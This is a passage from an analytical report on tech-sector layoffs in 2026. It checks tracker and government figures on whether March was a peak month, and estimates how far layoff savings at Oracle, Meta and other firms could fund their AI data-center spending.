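The closest official measure is layoffs and discharges in the US information sector, which includes software publishers, web search and data hosting companies, but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. The measure covers firings for misconduct and the end of temporary jobs as well as ordinary layoffs. That helps explain why the US figure for one sector is higher than the worldwide total on Layoffs.fyi.

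The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the March figure at 66,000. Its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026), published in August, gives a revised figure of 60,000. The table uses the most recent figure for each month, and the latest ones come from the bureau's November release (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

| Month | Layoffs and discharges in the US information sector |
|---|---|
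| March 2025 | 36,000 |
| December 2025 | 42,000 |
| January 2026 | 50,000 |
| February 2026 | 53,000 |
| **March 2026** | **60,000** |
| April 2026 | 55,000 |
| May 2026 | 44,000 |
| June 2026 | 54,000 |
| July 2026 | 38,000 |
| August 2026 | 42,000 |
| September 2026 | 46,000 (preliminary) |

March is the highest month in the table, but layoffs had been rising since December and the increase from February was small. The original estimate of the increase was 13,000, below the 20,000 needed for statistical significance at the 90% level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). The revision cut the increase to 7,000.

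The change over a full year is more striking. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that the information sector's monthly layoff rate had risen from 1.3% to 2.4% of employment, the largest increase of any sector. The 2.4% figure has since been revised to 2.2%, which still gives information the largest increase, but only by about a tenth of a point over professional and business services.

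The survey shows a real worsening over the year but no clear spike in March. The lack of a spike is weak evidence against the trackers, because the survey could hardly have registered their two largest entries that month, Dell and Oracle. Dell's departures came before March, and computer making counts as manufacturing. Most of Oracle's staff work abroad, and the survey would count those laid off in Washington and California only when they left the payroll, around June 1.

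Oracle's US layoffs should appear in June, if they appear anywhere. Layoffs in the information sector rose by 10,000 that month, and Economic Policy Institute's *Employment change by industry (thousands) between May and June 2026* (2026) uses government data to show that the sector lost 9,000 jobs between May and June. The timing fits Oracle, but a rise of 10,000 is well within the survey's normal error, and other tech companies were also cutting staff.

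Two other parts of the survey show larger increases in March. At private workplaces with 5,000 or more employees, layoffs rose from 18,000 in February to 42,000 in March, which the bureau later revised to 39,000. The bureau singled out this increase in its summary. But the figure includes every private industry, and the survey doesn't identify employers, so there is no way to tell how many of these workers were in tech.

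The other increase was in professional and business services, which CFO Brew cited as a sector with many tech roles. Layoffs there rose from 428,000 in February to 561,000 in March (initially reported as 527,000). The increase of 133,000 is almost three times the entire Layoffs.fyi total, so tech layoffs can explain only a small part of it. The sector also includes lawyers, cleaners and temporary workers.

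Employment figures are even less suited to detecting the March layoffs. They count people who worked or received pay during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and Oracle sent its emails on the 31st, so a fall in March employment must have had other causes.

Employment fell in computer systems design, the part of professional and business services that includes custom programming and IT consulting. FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2025) shows a decline from 2,418,700 jobs in July 2025 to 2,403,200 in November, or about 3,900 a month. The first estimate for March 2026 showed a much larger loss of about 13,200 jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the industry gained 1,700 jobs in May, and the bureau's report *The Employment Situation* (2026) showed 172,000 new jobs across the economy that month.

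The March drop is the closest thing to a spike in the employment data, though a later revision could shrink it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics periodically checks its monthly estimates against more complete records. Its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published on August 28, gives the first results for March 2026. The bureau found 87,000 more jobs in the information sector than it had estimated, a correction of 3%. That correction is nearly twice the 45,800 layoffs that Layoffs.fyi recorded, and the bureau won't publish the final figure until February 2027.

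## Was March 2026 exceptional, and did the cuts continue?

By Layoffs.fyi's figures, March 2026 was the worst month for tech layoffs since early 2023, so the Journal's claim that it was the worst in at least two years was, if anything, an understatement. But March ranks first only because of its entries for Oracle and Dell. With Oracle's entry lowered to 21,000 and Dell's removed, March's total is 25,800, only about 1,000 more than January 2026 and about 3,000 fewer than May. Tech companies kept cutting jobs after March, though much more slowly from June onward.

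### The tracker's record since 2022

The worst year by far was 2023. The 2022 and 2023 totals below are from IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), the 2024 total is from NerdWallet, and the last two totals are from Free Press Journal.

| Year | Layoffs.fyi total | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | April 2024 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | April 2024 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | April 2026 |
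| 2025 | 122,606 | September 2, 2026 |
| 2026, through September 2 | 123,305 | September 2, 2026 |

More than 170,000 of the 2023 layoffs came in the first quarter (Panda, 2026, *One month into 2026, global tech and startup layoffs near 25,000*), an average of about 57,000 a month, well above the 45,800 recorded for March 2026. The tracker's total for January 2023 alone had reached 54,101 by the 20th, the day Google announced 12,000 cuts (Morris, 2023, *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year's number*).

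Layoffs then fell to roughly 10,000 a month for the rest of 2023. DP Tribune's *Tech layoffs balloon in January* (2024) reported 23,670 for January as of the 26th, already the most in any month since March 2023. A week later, Free Press Journal's *Layoff Wave* (2024) reported 31,751, which includes the first days of February.

By April 25, 2024, the tracker had recorded nearly 75,000 layoffs for the year. Subtracting January's 31,751 leaves about 43,000 for February, March and most of April combined, so none of those months can have matched 45,800. The Journal's two-year comparison covers the months after that, so March 2026 was the highest month in three years on the figures published at the time. The tracker chart in TechRadar begins in 2024, which may be why the coverage looked back only two years.

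### March against January and May

Layoffs.fyi's totals for the first five months of 2026 were very uneven.

| Month | Layoffs.fyi total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | 24,818 | Reported in early February |
| February | About 11,100 | First-quarter total minus January and March |
| March | 45,800 | Reported in late April |
| April | At most about 6,000 | Remainder of the June 6 total, including early June |
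| May | 28,889 | Reported in early June |

The May figure comes from IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026), which put March slightly higher by then, at over 46,000. The February and April numbers are calculations that assume Lee did not change the other months' entries in the meantime.

January is the best month to compare with March because its largest entry is reliable. On January 28, Amazon told about 16,000 corporate employees that they would lose their jobs. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) described this as the second part of a 30,000-person layoff that began in October 2025.

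Amazon's full layoff was therefore as large as Oracle's original entry, but Amazon split the announcement between two months. If it had announced all 30,000 in January, that month's total would have been about 38,800, which is still below 45,800 but above the March total if either Oracle's entry is revised or Dell's is removed. Which month has the highest total depends partly on when a few very large employers announce layoffs.

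The next table sets the recalculated March totals against January 2026, May 2026 and the 31,751 from the start of 2024.

| Version of March | Total | Against January 2026 | Against May 2026 | Against January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As shown in late April | 45,800 | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Oracle revised to 21,000 | 36,800 | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dell removed | 34,800 | Higher | Higher | Higher |
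| Oracle revised and Dell removed | 25,800 | Higher by 982 | Lower | Lower |
| Dell removed, Oracle at 20,000 | 24,800 | Lower by 18 | Lower | Lower |

March keeps its lead if only one of the two entries changes, but loses most of it if both do. With Dell removed, March's total exceeds January's if Oracle laid off more than about 20,000 people, May's if it laid off more than 24,100, and January 2024's if it laid off more than 27,000. All three thresholds fall within TD Cowen's range of 20,000 to 30,000.

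The upper end of that range also predates the layoff. Panda wrote on February 3, eight weeks before the emails went out, that Oracle was said to be planning as many as 30,000 job cuts. The tracker's original entry for Oracle matches that early figure, which could not have been a count of the people affected.

If March's total was 25,800, other months in the Journal's two-year window may also have had more layoffs. Panda put April 2025 at more than 25,000, so that month's exact total could be higher than March's. Layoffs.fyi recorded about 78,000 layoffs between late April and December 2024, and a single month in that period could also have exceeded 25,800. March was clearly one of the heavier months since early 2023, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the heaviest.

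### How firm is the May total?

May looks worse than the recalculated March, but its total also has weaknesses. Business Today (2026) listed May's largest cuts as nearly 8,000 at Meta, 4,760 at the payments company PayPal and more than 4,000 at the networking equipment maker Cisco.

Meta announced its cuts on April 23. In the spring, Lee dated them to April 17, but he seems to have moved them to May later. The tracker's total for the year rose by 24,467 between late April and June 6, less than the 28,889 it showed for May alone. The remaining 6,000 or so layoffs for April and early June are also too few to include Meta's 8,000. Moving Meta's cuts to May 20, the day they took effect, would explain both discrepancies.

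Counting Meta's cuts in the month they were announced would lower May's total to about 20,900. That total also includes 4,760 cuts at PayPal. According to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026), PayPal planned to cut about 20% of its staff over two to three years, and it was unclear how many of the 4,760, if any, would leave in May. Excluding them too would lower the total to about 16,100.

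Correcting May's count as strictly as March's therefore puts March back above May and leaves it about level with January. The best single comparison is 25,800 layoffs in March against 24,818 in January, a difference too small to mean anything.

Without each month's two largest entries, March had the fewest layoffs of the three months. January had about 7,200, March 4,800 and May 16,100. The May figure included 3,000 cuts at Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, and others at Uber, Cloudflare and Coinbase.

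The US count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas also puts the peak later than March. Its tech figure was 18,720 for March, 33,361 for April and 38,242 for May. Tom's Hardware's *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (2026) reported that May's figure was the industry's highest in nearly two years. Challenger seems to have left Oracle out of its March figure, but adding even 15,000 Oracle layoffs would only bring March to about April's level. March would pass May only if roughly 19,500 Oracle layoffs were added, all of them counted as cuts by a US employer.

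### What happened to the running total?

Layoffs.fyi's total for 2026 grew quickly in May and then almost stopped.

| Date | Layoffs.fyi total for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Late April | 92,272 |
| June 6 | 116,739 |
| June 22 | More than 119,800 |
| Around July 1 | 121,462 |
| September 2 | 123,305 |

TechSpot (2026) reported the July figure, which covered 197 companies. By September the list had 289 companies, but the number of layoffs had risen by only 1,843.

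That increase is smaller than Microsoft's July layoff of about 4,800, probably because the summer revision took about 9,000 jobs off Oracle's entry.

If that change accounts for all of the removals, Lee added about 10,800 new layoffs in July and August, or 5,400 a month. Nearly half were at Microsoft. The summer had far fewer layoffs than January, March or May, but more than the running total suggests.

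### When did 2026 pass 2025?

Free Press Journal reported on September 2 that the 2026 total had passed the total for all of 2025 by 699 layoffs. That lead is smaller than several revisions Lee has made to either year's count.

The 2026 layoff count passed the 2025 total partly because the 2025 total had fallen. Oneindia put the 2025 total at 124,201 in the spring. Around July 1, TechSpot wrote that 2026 was about 3,000 layoffs short of it, which implies a 2025 total of about 124,500. By September the 2025 total was 122,606. The 2026 count on September 2 was still 896 below Oneindia's figure.

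Dell's 11,000 layoffs affect this comparison even more. They were still in the 2026 total in September, although most of the departures happened in 2025. Without them, 2026 would have been about 10,300 behind.

Still, Layoffs.fyi recorded layoffs at a faster pace in 2026 than in 2025. The total without Dell was 112,305 after eight months, compared with about 82,000 for eight average months of 2025. This comparison doesn't depend on the exact date of the crossing, which matters little.

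### Later cuts

Meta's layoff of about 8,000 employees, which took effect on May 20, was the largest single layoff after March. The company also moved about 7,000 other employees to teams working on AI at that time, according to a source quoted in OPB's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). Those employees stayed at Meta, so they don't belong in a layoff count.

Free Press Journal cited reports in early September that Oracle was also laying off around 3,000 people in India that month. The headcount in Oracle's annual report is as of May 31, so these cuts would come on top of the 21,000. Zillow, which runs a property website, cut 500 jobs.

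In October, eBay, Netflix and the video game publisher Electronic Arts made further cuts, according to TechRepublic. Its October 23 article put the year's total at 196,349, but that number comes from TrueUp, not Layoffs.fyi. Subtracting the 123,305 from September therefore doesn't show that tech companies laid off about 73,000 people in seven weeks.

TrueUp's total is best compared with its own figure for 2025, which IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) gives as 245,953. In late March, TrueUp counted 704 layoffs a day, a pace that would have reached about 265,000 by the end of the year. By October 23, the average for 2026 had fallen to 663 a day, slightly below the 2025 average of 674.

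TrueUp's data, unlike that of Layoffs.fyi, does not show 2026 as a worse year than 2025, but it does show the same slowdown. About half of the 2026 layoffs that TrueUp recorded came in the first quarter, at nearly 34,000 a month. The average from April to October 23 was about 14,000 a month.

### The record to early December

Challenger's figures, which run through November, show the clearest slowdown. US-based tech employers announced 123,653 cuts from January through May and 54,797 from June through November. The monthly average fell from about 24,700 to 9,100.

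Through May 2026, tech employers announced over 65% more job cuts than in the same period of 2025. Through November, the increase was only 16%, with 178,450 cuts against 153,536. Based on those percentages, tech employers announced about 30% fewer cuts from June through November than in the same months of 2025, so the increase for the year came from January through May.

Tech still leads all industries for the year, with 26% of announced cuts, about double its 13% share in the first eleven months of 2025. Its share rose mostly because employers in other industries announced about half as many cuts as a year earlier. That drop was largely due to a 92% fall in government cuts.

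Bramwell (2026) reported in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* that US employers across all industries announced 43,994 cuts in October, the fewest for any October since 2023. In November the total rose 71% to 75,321, led by consumer products companies. Tech employers announced 6,949 cuts that month, 44% fewer than in November 2025 and below their own average for June through October. This was 9% of all US cuts announced in November, compared with 31% in March.

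## Could cutting staff pay for AI?

Savings from layoffs can cover only a small part of what the largest tech companies spend on AI. Meta's 8,000 layoffs produce savings equal to about 2% of its capital expenditure for 2026, and Oracle's March layoffs probably produce savings equal to between 4% and 11% of one year's. But the savings recur every year and improve the figures that lenders and shareholders watch, so a company can still have a financial reason to cut staff.

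### How a payroll cut frees money

A company pays its staff in cash and records the cost as an expense in the same year. Capital expenditure, such as buying a building or chips, also uses cash at the time of purchase, but the company deducts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the asset. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips that will last five years. It also lays off 1,000 people who cost $200,000 a year each, and pays them a total of $50 million in severance. The table leaves out tax, interest and any income from the chips.

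| Change, in millions of dollars | Cash, year 1 | Profit, year 1 | Cash, each later year | Profit, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | −1,000 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Payroll saved | +200 | +200 | +200 | +200 |
| Severance | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −850 | −50 | +200 | 0 |

The layoffs offset only 15% of the cash cost in the first year, but they offset three-quarters of the reduction in profit that year and all of it from the second year on. Over five years they pay for everything except the severance. This assumes the company buys chips only once. If it buys another $1 billion of them every year, depreciation grows while the payroll savings stay at $200 million.

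Pay in company stock lowers profit but uses no cash, so laying off someone who is paid partly in stock raises profit by more than it raises free cash flow.

A company can cut staff to pay for AI even if AI doesn't do the work of the people who leave. It may drop their projects or give the work to colleagues. A company could also replace workers with AI tools that it rents cheaply, without building a data center. Both can happen at the same company, but heavy spending on chips is not by itself evidence that AI has replaced anyone.

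### How much are the companies spending?

In April, the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted put the expected 2026 capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $674 billion. By late October, the companies' own guidance added up to as much as $740 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That $66 billion increase in six months is many times what any of these companies could save through layoffs.

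| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion in 2026 | −$42.4 billion in the 12 months to September 30 |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion in 2026 | Negative in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion in 2026 | Positive in the third quarter |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |
| Oracle | $55.7 billion in the year to May 31, 2026 | −$23.7 billion in the same year |

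Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's figure includes spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. In February it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and in July it raised the plan to $220 billion.

Amazon's free cash flow had been a positive $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). The company still made a $20.7 billion profit in the third quarter alone. A company can be very profitable and still run short of cash because it hasn't yet deducted most of the cost of its new data centers from its profit.

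Meta's free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion, from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to −$2.1 billion a year later. Its capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion over the same period, to $34.9 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The extra spending more than accounts for the fall in free cash flow.

Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the fiscal year that ends in May 2027. TMTPost's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元* reported in June that Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, expected a net cash outflow of $70 billion. Customer prepayments and timing differences account for the other $20 billion to $25 billion. Oracle's customers may therefore be putting more money into its data centers than the company saves through layoffs.

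### Oracle's savings

The most widely quoted estimate of Oracle's savings comes from the bank TD Cowen, which also supplied the estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts. In March, The Next Web reported that the bank expected the cuts to free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash flow. That report gave no time period, but The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* later described the savings as yearly.

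Dividing $8 billion by 20,000 jobs gives $400,000 a job, and dividing $10 billion by 30,000 gives about $333,000. Both numbers are too high for Oracle. Its total operating expenses were $46.8 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its annual report, and it averaged about 151,500 employees (the midpoint of its headcounts at the start and end of the year). That is about $309,000 per employee, which includes electricity, depreciation, advertising and severance as well as pay.

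TD Cowen's numbers could be right if the people Oracle laid off cost far more than average, but that seems unlikely because 12,000 of them were reportedly in India. The bank may also have counted savings other than pay, such as office space or canceled projects. Dividing the lowest savings estimate by the largest layoff estimate still gives a high figure of $267,000 a job.

A better estimate starts with the Oracle costs that are mostly pay. Research and development, sales and marketing, services, and general administration together cost about $24.5 billion, including stock pay, or roughly $162,000 per employee. That total includes some other expenses, such as advertising and outside contractors, but leaves out the pay of people who run the data centers and support the software. Adding an assumed $5 billion for those employees raises the average to about $195,000.

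The next table uses a range of $160,000 to $200,000 a job.

| Number laid off | Yearly savings | Share of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | $2.4 billion to $3.0 billion | 4% to 5% |
| 20,000 | $3.2 billion to $4.0 billion | 6% to 7% |
| 30,000 | $4.8 billion to $6.0 billion | 9% to 11% |
| TD Cowen's estimate | $8 billion to $10 billion | 14% to 18% |

Even the savings TD Cowen estimated would cover less than a fifth of one year's capital expenditure. All of these proportions will be lower in fiscal 2027, because Oracle plans to spend much more. The cash savings are also smaller than the figures in the table, because about $4.8 billion of Oracle's yearly staff costs is paid in stock.

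Oracle recorded $1.84 billion in restructuring and other costs for fiscal 2026, nearly all of it for severance and other exit costs. Savings of $3.2 billion to $4.0 billion a year would cover that in six or seven months. But the layoffs probably lowered profit for fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31. People laid off on March 31 saved Oracle at most two months' pay by then, or about $670 million for 20,000 people at $200,000 a year each, while restructuring costs for March through May were about $858 million.

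Oracle had realized little of the savings by then, according to its annual report. Sales and marketing expenses fell by $320 million, mainly because of lower employee costs, but employee costs in research and development rose by $234 million. Infrastructure expenses in the cloud and software business rose by $5.7 billion. Oracle says that investments, including in its cloud infrastructure, offset some of its restructuring savings. This supports the idea that the company moved money from staff to data centers, but Oracle doesn't say how much.

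Oracle paid for far more of the construction by borrowing than it could have through layoffs. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion during the year, $23.7 billion less than its capital expenditure. It borrowed $43.0 billion by issuing notes, raised $5.0 billion from preferred stock and received $4.9 billion from selling investments, mainly its stake in the chip company Ampere.

### Meta's savings

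Meta's savings are even smaller relative to its spending. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, estimated in April that the company's job cuts could save $3 billion a year, according to the Investor's Business Daily article on the ComSoc page. If Mahaney had 8,000 jobs in mind, that is $375,000 a job. Meta's total costs per employee are too high to serve as a useful ceiling, as Oracle's do, so the table also includes a figure below $375,000 and one above it. It compares the savings with $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's guidance for 2026.

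| Assumed yearly cost per employee | Savings from 8,000 layoffs | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% |
| $375,000 | $3.0 billion | 2.1% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.9% |

At $140 billion a year, Meta spends $3 billion in about eight days. The layoffs took effect on May 20, with just over seven months of the year left, so the savings within 2026 are lower than the table shows. At Mahaney's rate, they come to about $1.8 billion before severance.

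Including the 6,000 open positions that Meta canceled, at $375,000 each, raises the yearly savings to about $5.3 billion, or just under 4% of capital expenditure.

Within a week of announcing the layoffs, Meta raised its capital expenditure guidance from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. The midpoint rose by $10 billion, more than the layoffs would save in three years by Mahaney's estimate. Some analysts noted that Meta left its forecast of total expenses for 2026 unchanged despite the layoffs. Mahaney had written that the savings would probably go back into investment.

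Meta's third-quarter results are consistent with that. Meta (2026) reported costs and expenses of $51.6 billion, up 68% from a year earlier. About $9.9 billion of that was a legal settlement over young people's safety. Excluding the settlement, costs rose by about $11 billion, or 36%, while the layoffs were saving perhaps $750 million a quarter.

### What if they cut everyone?

In July, the Financial Times counted nearly 50,000 job cuts at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft, about 6% of their corporate staff, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars*. At a generous $400,000 a job, those cuts would save about $20 billion a year. That would cover a little over 3% of the four companies' capital expenditure, which is about $590 billion based on Oracle's fiscal 2026 figure and the latest guidance for the others.

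The Financial Times percentage implies that the four companies had about 830,000 corporate employees in total. Dismissing all of them, assuming the same cost per job, would have saved about $330 billion, a little over half of the companies' capital expenditure. Payroll is too small to fund spending on this scale, so most of the money has to come from customers, lenders and shareholders.

### Why cut staff if the savings are so small?

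One reason is that the savings recur every year, so a company can use them to pay interest on debt. Oracle's fixed-rate notes from fiscal 2026 carry interest rates between 4.45% and 6.85%. At 6%, a permanent saving of $4 billion a year would cover the interest on about $67 billion of borrowing, which is more than Oracle's entire capital expenditure for the year. The same saving would also cover most of Oracle's actual interest bill, which rose by $1.0 billion to $4.6 billion.

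Lenders also look at debt in relation to earnings. Oracle aims to bring its net debt below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029, according to *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026). EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, so cash pay reduces it but depreciation on a data center does not. At a ratio of 3.5, each $1 billion cut from payroll allows $3.5 billion more debt, so saving $4 billion would allow $14 billion more.

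Oracle had good reason to worry about its lenders. By Ehsan's figures, it had $125.3 billion of borrowings and $36.4 billion of cash. The Next Web reported in March that several US banks had raised the cost of lending for some Oracle data center projects or stepped back from them. The bond manager PIMCO had to take about $10 billion of one $16.3 billion financing after banks withdrew. Such a company benefits from showing that it can control its costs, even if the savings are modest.

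But Oracle could also have saved cash by suspending its dividend. It paid $5.8 billion in dividends during fiscal 2026, nearly as much as 30,000 layoffs would save in a year at $200,000 each. A suspension would have freed that money at once and without severance, but it would also have angered shareholders and might have alarmed lenders. Oracle chose to keep paying the dividend while it cut staff, and a shortage of cash didn't force that choice.

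The cash explanation is harder to apply to Microsoft. The company generated almost $183 billion from operations in its latest fiscal year and was the only one of the four largest spenders with positive free cash flow in the third quarter. It still offered voluntary retirement in April and announced around 4,800 job cuts in July. It may have wanted to protect its future cash flow.

Layoffs can affect profit more than cash. Assuming Oracle's $55.7 billion of new assets last seven years on average, they will add about $8 billion a year in depreciation. Savings of $3.2 billion to $4.0 billion would offset 40% to 50% of that. Under the same assumption, Meta would have $20 billion of new depreciation a year, and $3 billion in savings would offset 15% of it. Both companies plan more construction, so these percentages will fall unless they make further cuts.

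### Revenue per employee as a target

Companies may also cut staff to improve revenue per employee, which investors use as a rough measure of efficiency. The Journal article that Low reposted gives a median of about $669,000 for tech companies in the S&P 500. Those worth more than $1 trillion average a little over $2 million. Oracle's figure was less than a third of Microsoft's. Analysts asked US tech companies about efficiency 29 times over two rounds of earnings calls, nearly triple the rate two years earlier.

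Layoffs can quickly raise revenue per employee, as Oracle's figures show. Based on headcount at the end of each year, Oracle's revenue per employee rose 35%, from about $354,000 in fiscal 2025 to $478,000 in fiscal 2026. With the old headcount it would have risen only to $416,000, so the smaller workforce accounts for about half of the increase and higher revenue for the other half.

Oracle's revenue per employee is still well below the median of $669,000. To reach the median on its fiscal 2026 revenue, the company would have to shrink to about 101,000 employees, 40,000 fewer than it had in May. If Oracle is aiming for the industry norm, it could keep cutting jobs even if it stopped building data centers.

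Revenue per employee is a crude target, though. A company can raise it by replacing employees with contractors, who do the same work but don't appear in the headcount. In Oracle's services business, employee costs fell by $54 million while contractor costs rose by $37 million. Renting out data centers also raises revenue per employee without making anyone more productive, because that business needs a lot of equipment but relatively few people.

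Competition between executives may also matter. Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, told Investor's Business Daily that companies wanted to look aggressive about AI and were trying to outdo each other. If she is right, a layoff can help a company signal this even when it saves little money.

### Did investors reward the cuts?

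Investors rewarded some layoffs but not others. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, had the clearest success. Its shares rose more than 20% after it announced on February 26 that it would cut about 4,000 jobs, 40% of its staff. The shares had been down about 16% for the year before the announcement and were up 8% at the end of April, according to the article on the ComSoc page, so the gain lasted at least two months. But Block released its quarterly results at the same time, and when Morgan Stanley's analysts upgraded the stock, they mentioned the company's overall momentum as well as the cuts.

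By contrast, Pinterest's shares slumped after it announced layoffs focused on AI in January. Analysts at RBC Capital said investors saw the cuts as a sign that revenue would fall short.

Meta's shares slipped on the day it announced its layoffs and fell further when it raised its spending guidance the following week. By contrast, its cuts in late 2022 and early 2023 had helped set off a large rally. The savings from those cuts had seemed likely to go to shareholders, but in 2026 investors could see that Meta intended to spend the new savings on data centers.

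In October, Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading even though its free cash flow had turned negative. Gerut attributes the rise to revenue growth and the progress of Meta's new AI products. Shareholders seem willing to accept heavy spending when sales are growing fast enough.

The evidence on Oracle concerns its spending and borrowing more than its layoffs. In June, ten weeks after the layoffs, investors reacted badly to its AI investments even though its revenue and earnings beat expectations (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats*). On October 28, Oracle promised to limit new financing to $20 billion through fiscal 2030 and forecast that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028. The limit on borrowing raised the share price, which seven months with a smaller payroll had not done.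 The shares rose 10.7% that day, to $144.54, but Ehsan notes that they were still about 49% below their high of the past year.

Two days later, worries about AI spending helped push the Nasdaq down 2.9%, although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. Amazon's shares had dropped 7% in after-hours trading the previous evening, when the company reported its negative free cash flow. They fell even though Amazon had laid off 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026.

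These cases are too few, and too mixed up with other news, to show how investors usually respond to layoffs. A systematic study would need to look at many announcements, subtract the movement of the wider market and exclude cuts announced alongside quarterly results, as Block's were. At most, these examples show that executives had at least one recent success to copy, with no guarantee of repeating it.

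### Could the cuts cost more than they save?

The most common objection to the cuts is that they hurt the company making them. The Journal's reporters argued that layoffs lower morale and encourage other employees to leave, especially talented ones who can easily find work elsewhere. Some of those who leave may start competing companies. The reporters also expected layoffs to strengthen public opposition to AI and new data centers, which could slow the construction the cuts are meant to fund.

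Rehiring is another possible cost. The research firm Gartner predicted that about half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire for those roles within a year. Those companies would pay for both severance and recruitment in return for a few months of savings.

The usual reply is that many tech companies had more people than they needed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said many companies were overstaffed by 50% to 75%. If he is right, they could cut many jobs without losing much work. The coverage in Investor's Business Daily included no evidence from him for a number that large, but some companies did grow very fast. Snap's last reported headcount was 65% above its level before the pandemic, and the company had never consistently made a yearly operating profit.

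Meta's history provides some evidence for each side. Its headcount fell 22% in 2023, from a peak of 86,482 to roughly 67,500, and its business then grew quickly, which suggests that the cuts did no lasting harm. But by March 2026 headcount had risen by about 10,500, to 77,986, which was more than the 8,000 jobs Meta then decided to cut. Much of the payroll saving from 2023 had therefore lasted less than three years. Meta may have hired people with different skills, in which case the earlier layoffs did more to change its workforce than to save money.

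Meta would lose the $3 billion in savings if the layoffs delayed products or weakened its advertising business enough to lower annual revenue by a little over 1%. Its revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter, or more than $250 billion a year at that rate.

Oracle faces a version of this risk in its older software business. In fiscal 2026, it earned $19.8 billion from software support, more than the $18.1 billion it earned from cloud infrastructure. Support revenue grew by only 1%, which makes the support business a natural place to look for savings, but that revenue also helps pay for the data centers. Losing a tenth of it would cost Oracle about $2 billion a year, at least half of what 20,000 layoffs are likely to save. But many customers depend on Oracle's databases and can't easily switch, so Oracle has more room to cut than most companies.

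The threat from new competitors is the most speculative of these objections. A startup founded in 2026 by former employees would need years to take much business from Meta or Oracle, and one that wanted to build large AI models would have to raise enormous amounts of money for chips. A startup could more easily compete in software that runs on rented computers. The companies cutting staff might gain from that, since several of them rent out the computers.

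### Companies the explanation doesn't fit

Oracle is the only large contributor to the March total whose layoffs fit the idea of reducing staff to pay for data centers. Meta's 8,000 layoffs and Microsoft's retirement offer, which received most of the attention when the Journal published its article, came in April.

Dell sells AI servers, so other companies' spending on data centers should bring it money. Dell may have had good reasons to cut costs, but paying for a giant data center program of its own was not an obvious one.

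Epic Games isn't building AI data centers. Together, Dell and Epic Games account for about 26% of the 45,800 layoffs. Paying for AI could still explain most of the March layoffs, but only because most of them were at Oracle.

Heavy AI spending doesn't always lead to a smaller workforce either. The corporate card provider Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that headcount rose 10.2% in the two years after companies adopted AI, according to PYMNTS. The companies that spent most on AI accounted for all of that growth, though this may be because fast-growing companies are quicker to buy AI tools. Those tools cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to build data centers, so the companies' budgets were probably never strained the way Oracle's was.

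## What reasons did employers give, and can they be trusted?

Among the companies behind the March total, only Atlassian clearly named AI when it announced its layoffs. Oracle gave its employees a different reason in March, then in June added AI as one of several causes. Based on the reasons companies gave at the time, about 3% of the 45,800 layoffs were AI-attributed, meaning that the employer or the press linked them to AI, whatever the real cause. If all of Oracle's layoffs are included, the share rises to about 69%.

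### What the companies said

The table also includes Block because the company's explanation for its cuts shaped much of the later coverage. Block announced those cuts in February, and they aren't part of the March total.

| Company | Jobs in the March total | Main reason given | AI's role, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 30,000 | "Broader organizational change" | Not mentioned in March, a partial cause in June |
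| Dell | 11,000 | Cost control | Not among the reasons |
| Atlassian | 1,600 | Money for AI and sales, higher profit | Changes which roles it needs, and how many |
| Epic Games | 1,000 | Less interest in *Fortnite* | None |
| Block | 0 (February) | Smaller teams using AI tools | The main cause |

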